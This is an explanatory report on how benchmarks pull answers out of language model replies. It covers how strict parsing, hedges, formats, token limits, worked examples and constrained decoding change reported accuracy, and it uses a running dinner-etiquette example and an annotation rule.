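# Answer extraction in language model benchmarks: how correct answers inside explanatory or hedged prose are scored as wrong

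## From a model's written reply to a score

In language model research, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions and their answers. Researchers ask a model the questions, compare each reply with the stored answer, and report the percentage of matches as the model's accuracy. Developers quote these percentages when they release a model, and other people use them to choose between models.

A program compares the model's answer with the reference answer, and it can compare labels or numbers much more easily than sentences. Language models mostly write sentences, so a step called answer extraction first reduces each reply to a single answer. When extraction goes wrong, a correct reply can be marked wrong, which makes the published accuracy lower than the share of questions the model got right. Extraction errors can also cause a wrong reply to be marked correct.

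Each benchmark question, or item, comes with a reference answer, which is treated as correct, and usually a short list of options. The researcher's program puts the question and any options into a prompt, the text sent to the model, and stores the reply. An extractor (a rule, a program or a second language model) then turns the reply into one answer or reports "no answer found". The item scores one point if the extracted answer matches the reference answer and zero otherwise, and accuracy is the average score over all items. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) describes the same steps but adds normalisation after extraction, which removes differences of notation so that 18, $18 and 18.0 count as the same number.

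### Starting dinner before the elders

Suppose one item asks whether, in a certain country, it is acceptable to start eating before the elders do. The options are "acceptable", "not acceptable" and "neutral", where "neutral" means that the country has no custom about it. The reference answer is "not acceptable". The model replies, "Most families would see this as not acceptable, though younger people in cities may not mind."

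Most people would read this as "not acceptable" with a qualification. The simplest scoring program uses exact matching, which awards the point only if the reply and the reference answer are the same string of characters. The reference answer is two words long and the reply is sixteen, so the model scores zero. Ignoring capitals and punctuation doesn't help, because the reply still contains fourteen extra words. The model would also have scored zero for the opposite answer, "acceptable", or for an irrelevant reply.

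The item is invented, but real benchmarks contain similar ones. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) contains about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, each ending with a question about whether someone behaved acceptably. In one, Michael empties his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The story is paired with an Egyptian custom of leaving a little food behind, so its label is "No". Stories in which the character follows the given custom are labelled "Yes", and those in which the character neither follows nor breaks it are labelled "Neutral".

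The third label is ambiguous. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that each Neutral item pairs a story with a rule from a different cultural region. The label therefore means that the rule does not apply, but the model sees only the option "Neither", with no explanation. The dinner reply is not neutral in this sense, since it reports a custom and adds who might ignore it. Someone who took "neutral" to mean "people differ" could still label it Neutral. The benchmark's designers have to decide how much a hedge should count against a reply before anyone writes an extractor.

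### Accuracy as a formula

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, put the whole procedure into one line:

Acc(f, s) = (1/N) Σ 1[s(t_i) = a_i]

N is the number of questions, indexed by i from 1 to N. Given question i and its options, the model f produces the text t_i. The extractor s takes the answer s(t_i) from that text, and a_i is the reference answer. The 1 in front of the square brackets is an indicator, which equals 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the matches, and dividing by N gives the share of questions where the extracted answer matches the reference.

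*Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026), an audit of the scoring code of benchmarks that combine pictures and text, defines s as a function that maps a reply to one of the k options or to a special value for "no answer". The special value never equals a reference answer. Under this rule, called strict scoring, an item on which the extractor finds nothing adds 0 to the sum but still counts in N, just as if the model had picked a wrong option.

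The formula defines accuracy for a model together with an extractor, not Acc(f) for the model alone. A researcher who changes s without changing any stored reply may well get a different percentage. Exact matching is also an extractor, one that accepts a reply only when the whole reply is a label. Verma therefore treats the extractor as part of the benchmark's definition.

This report uses two versions of accuracy, both of the form Acc(f, s) but with a different s. Raw accuracy is the share of questions scored correct when the program compares the unaltered reply with the reference answer, or applies the benchmark's strictest rule. Extracted accuracy is the share scored correct after a separate step has looked for the intended answer inside the reply. The model's reply to the dinner item is scored wrong under raw accuracy, but correct under extracted accuracy if the extractor finds the intended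 answer.

*PetriBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about systems whose state keeps changing, uses an extraction rule that is fairly typical of current practice. The prompt tells the model to end with "Final Answer:" followed by True, False or a whole number, depending on the question. The extractor searches for that phrase, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. If the phrase is missing, the extractor takes the last standalone True or False, or the last standalone whole number, in the reply. The result must match the reference answer exactly. The benchmark does not grade the reasoning, and replies that yield no answer count as incorrect and remain in the total, N.

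Scoring only the marked line would give a raw accuracy for this benchmark, and adding the fallback gives an extracted accuracy. With the fallback, correct answers still count when the reply omits the required phrase. But the fallback can also pick the wrong number, such as extracting 3 from a reply ending "the total is 12, which took 3 steps".

### Extraction failures and misreadings

An extraction failure is a reply from which the extractor gets no answer. A misreading is a reply from which it gets an answer the model did not give, whether the model gave a different answer or none.

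The dinner question can produce both errors. Suppose an extractor searches the reply for the three labels, longest first, and returns the first one it finds. It starts with the longest because "not acceptable" contains "acceptable", so a search that began with the shorter label would read every "not acceptable" as "acceptable". This extractor reads the hedged reply correctly. But the model might instead answer "No. Wait until the elders have begun." The meaning is plain, but the reply contains none of the labels, so the result is an extraction failure and the model loses a point it had earned. If the model answers "Visitors often think it is not acceptable, but nobody there minds", the extractor returns "not acceptable" and the model gains a point for the wrong answer.

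To see how this affects an average, suppose the model is asked the question once for each of four countries, and the reference answer is "not acceptable" each time.

| Reply | Exact matching | Label search | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not acceptable" | correct | correct | correct |
| "Most families would see this as not acceptable, though younger people in cities may not mind." | no answer found | correct | correct, with a hedge |
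| "No. Wait until the elders have begun." | no answer found | no answer found | correct |
| "Visitors often think it is not acceptable, but nobody there minds." | no answer found | correct | wrong |

Raw accuracy is 25%. The label search and the human reader both give 75%, but the label search scored two of the four replies incorrectly, and the two errors cancelled out in the total.

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025), a paper about changing a model's behaviour without retraining it, defends a simple extraction method by arguing that answers buried in text lose credit, stray numbers at the end of explanations gain it, and the two errors tend to cancel over a large evaluation. They might, but nothing in the scoring method makes them equally common. Strict scoring tends to lower scores, because a failure to extract an answer can never add a point. A misreading can add a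 point, remove one, or leave the score unchanged if it replaces one wrong answer with another.

Hasan and Lwowski call it over-credit when the rule scores an item as correct although the model did not give the reference answer, and under-credit when the rule scores an item as wrong although the model did give it. In their example of over-credit, the question was whether an industrial part was defective, with the options "Yes" and "No", and the model wrote "The object is a nail." The benchmark's code found no option letter, so it chose the option whose spelling was closest to the reply, however distant. That was "Yes", which was also the reference answer, so the model got the point. In their example of under-credit, a model answers "No." in words when the rule accepts only a letter, and it gets no point even if "No" is the right option.

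The cause is often a minor formatting difference. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026), a paper on using language models to classify security logs, describes an extractor that searched for a field named THREAT_TYPE while a small model kept writing "Threat Type". The search ignored capitalization but did not match a space to an underscore, so it missed the field. The program raised no error and recorded the item as a misclassification.

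Fixes to extraction rules can be as fragile as the rules themselves. A search for option letters will return B from "So the correct answer is not B", so the steering paper filters out text with cues such as "not", "incorrect" or "wrong". This is sensible when the answers are letters, but on the dinner question it would discard "not acceptable", which is the most important label to keep.

A results file that records only right or wrong doesn't show why a reply was marked wrong. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) records whether the extractor returned a valid letter for each reply and whether that letter matched the reference answer. *Macaron* (2026), a multilingual reasoning benchmark, separates empty replies from text in which the program could find no valid letter, and has a further category for replies that contained the correct answer but were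 scored as wrong.

The sorting is useful because "no answer found" is sometimes the right result. Molfese and colleagues' human annotators tagged some replies as having no valid answer. These included refusals, replies that hit the length limit, replies that argue for option C but end with "Answer: A", and replies that put a letter next to the text of a different option. An extractor that returned a letter for any of these would record an answer the model had not validly given.

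### From completing a line to writing a reply

The difficulty of scoring written answers automatically predates chatbots. The same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are the language models being tested. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who develop a widely used program for running benchmarks, call this the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). The most common workaround is multiple choice, which has a few options and one reference answer, so checking is mechanical as long as the reply is one of the options.

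In 2020 researchers could make sure that a model's answer was a single letter. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark with multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. They chose that format because free text was so hard to evaluate. One of the models they tested was GPT-3, which worked by continuing a text. Each prompt began by saying that it contained multiple-choice questions on a particular subject. Up to five solved questions followed, each ending with "Answer:" and a letter, and the new question came last, ending with "Answer:" and a blank. The obvious continuation was a letter. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D as the next piece of text and took the highest, so the model didn't even have to write the letter.

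Then developers began training models to hold conversations and follow instructions. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe in *My Answer is C* how such a model may open its reply with "Sure", or decline a question on a sensitive topic, where an older model would have produced the letter. These replies suit a conversation, but the first token may no longer be the answer, and the option with the highest first-token probability may differ from the one the model chooses in its text. Many companies also offer their models only through interfaces that withhold these probabilities. Biderman and colleagues note that an evaluator who wants an independent score must then let the model write a reply and extract the answer from it.

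Reasoning models write longer replies because they work through a problem in writing before they answer, and evaluators have to allow this to see what the models are capable of. The answer can then appear in almost any form. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows replies to MMLU questions that put the answer in a box in mathematical notation, or give the text of an option (such as "fornix") without its letter. One extraction rule tested in the paper takes the last standalone capital letter from A to D as the answer, and in one reply that letter was the C in a unit of measurement.

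A reply that ends with a clear answer letter can still be marked wrong. Hasan and Lwowski describe a reasoning model that copied out the list of options in its working before it answered. Several letters then matched the extractor's pattern, and the mark depended on whether the code kept the first match or the last. The same problem could arise with the dinner question if the model restated the three labels, called two other habits "not acceptable", and only then discussed the elders.

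## Deciding which replies count as correct

Strict scoring gives zero to both a blank reply and a correct answer with one extra word. To count how many of those zeros are mistakes, evaluators first have to decide what a correct reply is, which means sorting the rejected replies by what the model wrote.

Suppose the options in the dinner question now have letters: A for "acceptable", B for "not acceptable" and C for "neutral". The reference answer is still "not acceptable", and the scorer accepts only the exact reply "B". It would reject every reply below, though four of them should count as correct.

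| What the model did | Reply | Point? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained, then gave the label | "Elders start the meal as a sign of respect, so the answer is B." | Yes | The reply picks one option. |
| Gave the option's text without its letter | "Not acceptable." | Yes | Only option B has this text. |
| Answered in another language | "No es aceptable." | Yes, unless the test is of writing in a set language | The reply translates option B. |
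| Hedged, with a clear choice | "Usually not acceptable, though customs vary." | Yes | The reply states the usual custom. |
| Hedged, without a choice | "It depends on the family." | No | The reply favours no option. |
| Gave several answers | "A or B." | No | The model left the choice to the reader. |
| Argued for one option and answered another | "Starting first would insult the elders. Answer: A." | No | The reply supports two opposite answers. |
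| Refused | "I can't generalise about a culture's manners." | No | The reply contains no answer. |
| Ran out of space | "In most homes the eldest person eats first, and a guest who" | No | The reply stops before the answer. |

An explanation before the label is harmless, and it is normal from a model that works through problems in writing. Option text without a letter is nearly as clear, and it is right to give credit for it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests models that reason about audio, does so. Its extractor takes the text after the last answer tag and compares it with each option, ignoring capitalization and any letter in front. If no option matches exactly, it returns the first one that appears anywhere in that text. This search doesn't try the longest option first, so if A were "Acceptable" and B were "Not acceptable", it would read "Not acceptable in most homes" as A.

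Whether a correct answer in the wrong language should get credit depends on what the test is for. In *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) had native speakers mark models' answers to riddles from 57 communities, each defined by a language and a country. Their marking scheme gives full credit to a correct answer in English when the riddle is in another language, and the annotators put 515 replies in that category. This suits a test of cultural knowledge, but a test of whether a model can write Konkani would have to mark English replies wrong.

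Letters are easier to misread than words here. The third letter in a Russian list of options (А, Б, В) looks exactly like a Latin B, so an annotator has to check which list the model was using. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) avoids some of this ambiguity by searching for a closing phrase in the language of the question, and uses a second language model to read the reply if the search fails.

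A reply of "A or B" can't count as correct, because a model that named two of three options at random would include the right one two times in three. *SpatialViz-Bench* (2025), a test of spatial reasoning, gives credit on multiple-choice questions only if the extracted result contains exactly one option letter and that letter is correct. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) also describes an extractor that accepts a match only if there are no others. The one-option requirement should apply to the model's answer, not the whole reply, since a model may discuss A before it settles on B.

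Contradictory replies are more debatable. Molfese and colleagues' annotators gave them no credit, and they should get none even when the final letter is right. A program that reads only the last line would mark "Nobody there minds who starts. Answer: B" correct, although the explanation contradicts B. Multiple-choice exams ignore the working, and an evaluator can do the same if the rule is written down before the run and applies whether the final letter is right or wrong.

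Refusals and admissions of ignorance do not count as correct, but they are graded separately from wrong answers. *Probing Memes* grades replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted, following SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Nguyen and colleagues score replies from 0 to 3 and give "I don't know" a 1, between a wrong answer (0) and a partly correct one (2). Only a 3 counts towards accuracy, so scoring "I don't know" above a wrong answer does not change the accuracy figure.

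A cut-off reply may reflect the evaluator's length limit more than the model's knowledge. Rerunning the question with a higher limit is better than guessing how the reply would have ended.

### Hedges about customs

"Usually not acceptable, though customs vary" makes a claim about the country that would be false if most families there didn't mind. "It depends on the family" would be true almost anywhere, including countries where the reference answer is "acceptable". If a reply would still be true when most people in the country held the opposite view, a scorer can conclude that the model has not chosen an answer.

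Words such as "usually", "traditionally" and "I think" pass the test. Some other hedges look like choices but fail it. "Some elders may mind" is true even where most elders don't. "It depends on the family, so wait to be safe" gives advice that would be sensible in any country, without saying what the custom is. The earlier reply "No. Wait until the elders have begun" is different because the model answers the question before giving advice. "In villages it is not acceptable, but in cities nobody cares" makes two definite claims, but the question was about the country, and the model hasn't indicated which group is larger.

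The village-and-city reply might look like a contradiction. *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (Calvo-Bartolomé, Aldana and colleagues, 2025), a study of question answering from documents in several languages, distinguishes contradictions from cultural discrepancies. It defines a contradiction as two statements that are extremely unlikely to both be true, and a cultural discrepancy as two statements that come from different cultural settings, including places where practices or policies differ. In one of its examples, the first passage reports that most women give birth at home, usually with a grandmother's help, and the second that doctors encourage most women to have Caesareans. Both can be true because the first describes Afghanistan and the second Burma.

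Annotators should likewise record the village-and-city reply as "no choice" and keep "conflict" for replies that contradict themselves about the same people. Neither earns a point, but many conflicts show that a model is inconsistent, whereas many "no choice" replies may reflect real disagreement within the countries described.

The "neutral" option, C, covers replies that mean there is no custom, such as "Nobody there has a rule about it." It excludes "It depends on the family," which implies several customs. If annotators confused the two, a model could score a point on every item with a neutral reference answer by replying "it depends" to everything.

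Sometimes, though, "it depends" describes a country better than the reference answer, which may be little more than a majority opinion when the question is about customs. Rao and colleagues' checks of the NormAd stories show how much people can disagree even when most give the same answer. In one check, two graduate students labeled 480 stories, each shown with the relevant rule of etiquette. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement), and their labels matched 95.6% of the reference answers.

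In the other check, people labelled stories about their own culture knowing only the country and a general value, not a specific rule. Majority votes still matched 91.6% of the reference answers, but individuals agreed with each other much less (Fleiss's kappa was 0.63 and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45). The check covered only 12 stories for each of three countries, but it suggests that someone can know a country well and still disagree with the reference answer.

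Suppose 55% of people in one country object to starting a meal before the elders, and 95% do in another. A majority label would be "not acceptable" for both, so it wouldn't show that the reply "It depends on the family" describes the first country much better than the second.

Survey data can distinguish an accurate moderate answer from constant vagueness. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models' estimates with average survey ratings of 150 everyday scenarios in each society. A model's error is the distance between its estimate and the average, in points on the response scale, so a moderate estimate can be exactly right. The study also divides the spread of the model's estimates across societies by the spread of the survey averages, and a model that gave every society the same middling estimate would get a ratio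 of zero. However, an average can't distinguish a society where everyone is lukewarm from one evenly split between opposing views. To tell them apart, an evaluator would need the share of people who gave each answer.

Forcing a choice can also produce noise. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 opinion questions to five models, varying only the order of the answer scale and whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. The models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries in human answers. The paper also retests a finding by Mazeika and colleagues about which outcomes models prefer, such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. The finding did not replicate once the model could choose indifference. These questions were about the model's own preferences, while the dinner question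 is about a fact, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it is a reason to suspect that a model made to pick A or B on a custom that varies may be picking more or less at random.

A reply of "it depends" still shouldn't get the point when the question doesn't offer that option, because other models answered the question as set and risked being wrong. It is better to count these replies separately and see which items draw the most. If many models decline to choose on the same item, the item is probably flawed, and its designers can drop it or give every model an option such as "people differ".

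### Should format cost a model points?

In *URDUMMLU*, Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) defend strict scoring and publish enough figures to test their defence. The benchmark has 26,389 four-option questions in Urdu, on subjects from physics to Urdu literature. The researchers ran 30 models on every question twice, once with instructions in English and once in Urdu. Models must reply with exactly two lines, the first giving the letter of the chosen option and the second its text, copied character for character. The field names at the start of the lines are in English in both versions, so that one parser can read all the replies. A reply is invalid if the parser can't read it, it is malformed, or the request returned an error. Invalid replies score zero and stay in the total.

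The main reason Tabassum and colleagues give is comparability. Models differ widely in how reliably they follow the format, so calculating accuracy from only the readable replies would in effect test each model on a different set of questions.

The policy hardly matters for most of the models. With Urdu instructions, 25 of the 30 had invalid-output rates of 0.5% or less. The other five were small models: three from the BLOOMZ family, and Qalb and Alif, which their developers had tuned for Urdu. The table shows how their results changed when the instructions were in Urdu instead of English. The last column is accuracy on all questions divided by the share of valid replies.

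| Model | Invalid replies | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, valid replies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-1.7B | 2.5% → 24.7% | 29.5% → 23.0% | 30.2% → 30.6% |
| BLOOMZ-3B | 6.5% → 74.2% | 28.7% → 7.4% | 30.7% → 28.7% |
| BLOOMZ-7B | 11.1% → 34.5% | 26.5% → 20.6% | 29.8% → 31.4% |
| Qalb-1.0-8B | 0% → 11.3% | 34.8% → 31.5% | 34.8% → 35.6% |
| Alif-1.0-8B | 0.6% → 12.6% | 34.6% → 28.6% | 34.8% → 32.7% |

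Overall accuracy fell by between 3 and 21 percentage points, while accuracy on valid replies changed by about two points at most. Most of the fall therefore came from replies that the parser couldn't use. The last column measures the models' knowledge only roughly, because a model may produce more invalid replies on questions it is likely to get wrong, which would inflate its accuracy on the valid ones.

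Tabassum and colleagues print five invalid replies to show why strict parsing is necessary. One model repeated the word "Question:" dozens of times, and another copied out the start of the prompt. A third replied in Urdu that the question was unclear and asked the user to restate it. A fourth recited the assistant's role description from its instructions, and the last returned only a blank marker. Even a patient human reader would give all five zero. The examples justify keeping such replies in the total, but they don't show how to score a reply that states the right answer in a sentence.

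One argument for strict scoring is that following the answer format is part of the ability under test. UrduMMLU's prompt stated the format explicitly, and BLOOMZ-3B failed to follow it on three questions out of four. Reporting only its 28.66% accuracy on readable replies would hide this, as Tabassum and colleagues point out. But its overall accuracy of 7.40% is far below the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options, so it can't measure what the model knows, though it does fairly measure how useful the model would be to someone who needs answers in two lines. Tabassum and colleagues publish the invalid-output rate next to the accuracy, and readers need both because they can't tell from a single percentage whether a model lacks knowledge or formats its answers badly.

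A stronger reason for strict scoring is that software sometimes reads the replies. If a program takes the letter from the reply and acts on it, "Most families would see this as not acceptable" stops the program just as a blank would. The strict score is then the relevant one, at least if the benchmark's format resembles the program's. A developer can also put an extractor between the model and the program, and the useful score is then the model's score with that extractor. Someone choosing a chatbot for travel advice reads the replies directly, so an answer in a sentence works as well as a letter.

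Scorers can accept different wording and still require a definite answer. Lenient scoring would reward vagueness if it gave credit to "it depends" or "A or B", but that is no reason to mark "Not acceptable." wrong. Nguyen and colleagues' annotators gave full credit to 8,187 replies as valid alternatives to the reference answer, and gave zero to 9,195 for being too broad. One riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11", and the reference answer is *Schicksalstag* ("day of fate"), which refers to 9 November. The annotators accepted "Schicksalstag der Deutschen" but rejected "9. November" because it gives the date, not the name.

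Strict scoring is hard to justify when a developer presents the score as a measure of knowledge, because a lower score should then mean that the model knows less. Exact matching would badly distort the riddle results, since 43% of the roughly 49,400 replies that automatic rules or native speakers scored as correct did not match the reference answer exactly. Riddle answers can be worded in many ways, so exact matching should reject far fewer correct replies when the options are lettered. But Jo and colleagues applied five extraction methods to five reasoning models on lettered questions and concluded that the choice of method significantly influences the score.

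This objection applies only to replies that contain an answer. It doesn't justify leaving the others out of the total, which would let a model raise its score by not answering hard questions. *Promptception* (2025), a study of how prompt wording affects models that handle both images and text, first uses fixed rules to look for an option letter, then has a second language model read the replies in which the rules find none, and counts any still unresolved as incorrect. This policy is consistent with both points and is about right for a score presented as a measure of knowledge, but strict scoring is better for predicting how a model will behave inside a program with a fixed format.

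### A rule for two annotators

Any lenient policy depends on readers judging alike. Molfese and colleagues found that people seldom disagree about which option a model meant. Disagreement grows as the categories get finer. When second native speakers re-marked about 4,000 of the riddle answers, the two sets of marks agreed well on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.80). Agreement fell to 0.41 on the 13 detailed response types, even with partial credit for types that share a score. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this mostly to their guidelines, which did not specify, for example, whether a valid alternative needed its own label or could count as correct.

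A rule for questions with fixed options therefore needs only three codes besides the options: "no answer", "no choice" and "conflict". Two annotators apply the rule separately, without seeing the model's name or the reference answer.

1. Find the statement that answers the question for the country it names. Ignore restated options, remarks about other habits and the opinions of outsiders. If there is no such statement, because the model refused, asked for clarification, repeated the prompt or ran out of space, write "no answer". An answer that comes before the cut-off counts.
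2. Match the statement to an option by its letter, its wording or its meaning, in any language. If the letter and the wording point to different options, write "conflict".
3. If the model openly corrected itself, use the later answer. If it gave two options for the same people, or argued for one option and answered with another, write "conflict".
4. If the model hedged, suppose that most people in the country held the opposite view. If the reply would then be false, record the option it names. If it could still be true, write "no choice".
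5. Where the two annotators differ, a third applies steps 1 to 4. Then compare the recorded option with the reference answer. A match scores one point. Everything else scores zero, stays in the total and keeps its code in the results file.

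## Asking for an answer that can be found

Two annotators can sort almost any reply, but a benchmark with thousands of questions needs a program to do it, and how hard that is depends largely on the prompt. Suppose the dinner question lists the three options but doesn't specify a format. A chat model may then put "not acceptable" in its first sentence, its last, or the middle of a paragraph about table manners. Such replies show how the model would answer an ordinary user, but extracting the answer is harder because its position varies.

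### Asking for the letter only

The prompt can include an instruction such as "Reply only with the letter of your selection", one of several near-identical wordings in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026). If the model complies, even exact matching can score the answer correctly. But models often don't comply, and when they do, they may answer worse.

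Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured both effects on 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and another asked for only the final answer. In a third condition, the researchers wrote the start of the answer into the model's reply and stopped the model after 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left no room to reason.

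When the prompt asked for the answer alone, models still wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of questions in both GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. They did so on 32% of the logic and language tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. Roughly half to two thirds of these long replies contained a reasoning step. When the prompt told the models not to show any working "under any circumstances", a third of the replies were still long.

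Models often answered better when they ignored instructions to be brief. On the MATH-500 questions where they wrote at length anyway, 38.0% of their answers were correct. On the same questions, they got 17.7% right when the researchers cut their replies short and 46.9% when the prompt asked for reasoning. Enforcing short answers therefore makes replies easy to read but, at least in mathematics, lowers the score.

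The loss in accuracy is probably smaller for the dinner question. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, step-by-step prompting raised the median model's score by only 0.7 percentage points. Many newer models also reason separately before the visible reply, and Ariel and colleagues note that three leading developers no longer let users turn this off in their flagship models. Asking such a model for a bare letter should do little harm, because it has already reasoned before replying.

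An extractor can record the wrong answer when a model only partly follows its instructions. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), which studies models that keep reasoning after being told not to, includes a reply that begins "The answer is yes" but later corrects this to no. An extractor that takes the first match would record yes.

### Explanation first, answer last

A common compromise is to let the model explain and then ask for its answer in a set phrase at the end. The order matters because most language models write from left to right, so reasoning that comes after the answer can't improve it.

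*Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) shows this with a diffusion language model, which fills in blank positions over several passes and doesn't have to go from left to right. The researchers gave the model 247 GSM8K questions with three different instructions.

| Instruction | Median reply | Accuracy, blocks filled left to right | Accuracy, any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the final answer | 4 tokens | 45.7% | 45.7% |
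| Finish with "The answer is X" | 277 tokens | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Think step by step, then finish with "The answer is X" | 284 tokens | 85.4% | 72.9% |

Asking for a fixed ending was enough to get reasoning in 96% of replies. When the model could fill positions in any order, it could fill in the answer before the reasoning, and accuracy fell by 6.5 and 12.5 points.

The main risk of requiring a fixed phrase is that the model won't use it. In *CleanScore* (2026), two Qwen2.5 models wrote the required phrase in only 2.7% and 8.8% of their GSM8K replies. They put the answer in \boxed{} instead, a LaTeX typesetting command that draws a frame around its contents. The researchers then raised the token limit from 320 to 768 and let the extractor accept boxes, and the larger model's score rose from 71.0% to 93.0%. They made both changes at once, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

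Some prompts ask for the answer in `\boxed{}`. This is a good marker because it rarely appears in ordinary prose, but models misuse it. *Thinking Inertia* lists an empty box, a box with no closing brace, and a box containing a whole calculation, "170 + 23 - 20 - 13 = 160". *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) attributes most extraction failures on a mathematics benchmark to missing boxes rather than to trouble reading the mathematics inside a box.

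Further training can change these habits. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) compares a Llama model before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Neither version wrote a readable box when asked, so the extractor had to look for the letter elsewhere. It found one in 80 of the original model's 100 replies and 53 of the trained model's. Under strict scoring, the trained model scored 19 points lower, but on the replies the extractor could read, it got 75.5% right and the original got 73.8%. This comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ, but it gives no sign of a 19-point loss of ability.

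### Leaving enough room

A prompt that asks for an explanation needs a token limit high enough to fit both the explanation and the answer. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K and changed only the limit.

| Token limit | Replies cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

When the model's separate reasoning section was switched on, a limit of 256 tokens left none for the answer, and accuracy was 8.4%. Even a limit of 32,768 tokens was too low for 17 replies in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a test on legal documents. They used every token on reasoning and never reached a final answer.

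*Same question, different history* (2026), an audit of models in several languages, got complete answers from one reasoning model only about 23% of the time. Switching off its reasoning raised this to about 95%. This gave the audit enough answers to use, but it tested the model in a mode other than its default. Raising the output limit first is better where the budget allows. Verma recommends increasing it on a sample of questions until almost no reply reaches it and the score stops rising, then publishing the limit and the share of replies that hit it.

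### What worked examples teach

Evaluators often put a few solved questions before the real one, a practice called few-shot prompting (zero-shot prompting has none). Models tend to copy the form of the examples, including their length. When Ariel and colleagues showed their models five GSM8K questions with bare answers, the share of long replies fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. The examples raised average accuracy by 2.87 points where the models had no room to reason anyway, but lowered it by 5.67 points where the models had otherwise been free to reason, because they suppressed the working.

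Good examples can make answers much easier to find. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) used a task called Last Letter, in which a model joins the last letters of four names. With no examples, Qwen3-4B scored 32.1% when a fixed rule was used to extract its answers and 57.5% when a second model was used. With four examples, the scores were 75.5% and 76.4%, so the choice of extractor hardly mattered.

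Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025), in *FLARE*, found the opposite. They had GPT-4 Turbo sort 900 texts containing election misinformation into six types of manipulation, such as "Conspiracy" and "Trolling". For each prompt, the model classified every text six times, for a total of 5,400 classifications. It had to reply with a category, a colon and a short explanation. A text counted as a failure if none of its six replies was valid.

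| Prompt | Failed texts | Failure rate | Parsing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 13 | 1.4% | 0 |
| Two examples per category | 476 | 52.9% | 337 |
| Definitions, guiding questions and one example per category | 44 | 4.9% | 0 |

The prompt with two examples per category failed 38 times as often as the prompt without examples, and 70.8% of its failures were parsing errors. The third prompt also contained examples but produced no parsing errors, so examples alone can't be the cause of those errors.

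Madhavan and colleagues blame prefixes and extra text that the examples introduced. Many replies began with a label, as in "Classification: Conspiracy", and counted as failures even when the category was right. An example that labels its parts for a human reader can easily cause this, because the model copies the label along with the answer. The paper prints only the prompt without examples, so readers can't check whether "Classification:" appeared in the prompts that had them.

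Some of the "parsing errors" were seemingly sensible answers that the prompt didn't offer as categories, not mistakes in format. For example, GPT-4 Turbo replied "None" and "Not Applicable" to a text that praised Tennessee for innovation. The study covers one model and one task, so the 38-fold figure is a reason to test examples before using them, not a general estimate of the harm they do.

### Forcing the format

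A model may not follow a format requested in a prompt, but constrained decoding enforces it. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The decoding software sets the probability to zero for any token that would break the format, then scales up the others so that they add up to one.

The format is often JSON, which puts named fields inside braces. The dinner reply might need a "reason" field and then an "answer" field containing A, B or C. Suppose that at the answer field, the model gives "Usually" a probability of 50%, B 30%, A 15% and C 5%. The software removes "Usually", which doubles the remaining probabilities to 60% for B, 30% for A and 10% for C.

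Nguyen, Silva and colleagues use this to prove that the constraint can't hurt under certain conditions. For a correct answer Y* that is T tokens long,

P_constrained(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Z_t is the total probability the model gave to permitted tokens at step t. The example has one step and Z₁ is 0.5, so the chance of B rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Since no Z can be more than 1, dividing by it can't lower the chance of the correct answer.

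The proof assumes that the format permits the correct answer and that the model writes the same reasoning before the answer with and without the constraint. The second assumption is the contentious one, because a schema (the list of required fields) that leaves no room for reasoning, or puts the answer field first, changes what the model writes before it answers.

The wrong answer A also doubled in the example, from 15% to 30%, and the hedge disappeared. Constrained decoding can turn a reply that annotators would code as "no choice" into a confident-looking letter. The evaluator then sees no extraction failures, but some of the answers are guesses. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns about this in small models, where following a schema can take up much of the model's capacity, and calls the result "wrong answer, valid schema".

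### The dispute over structured output

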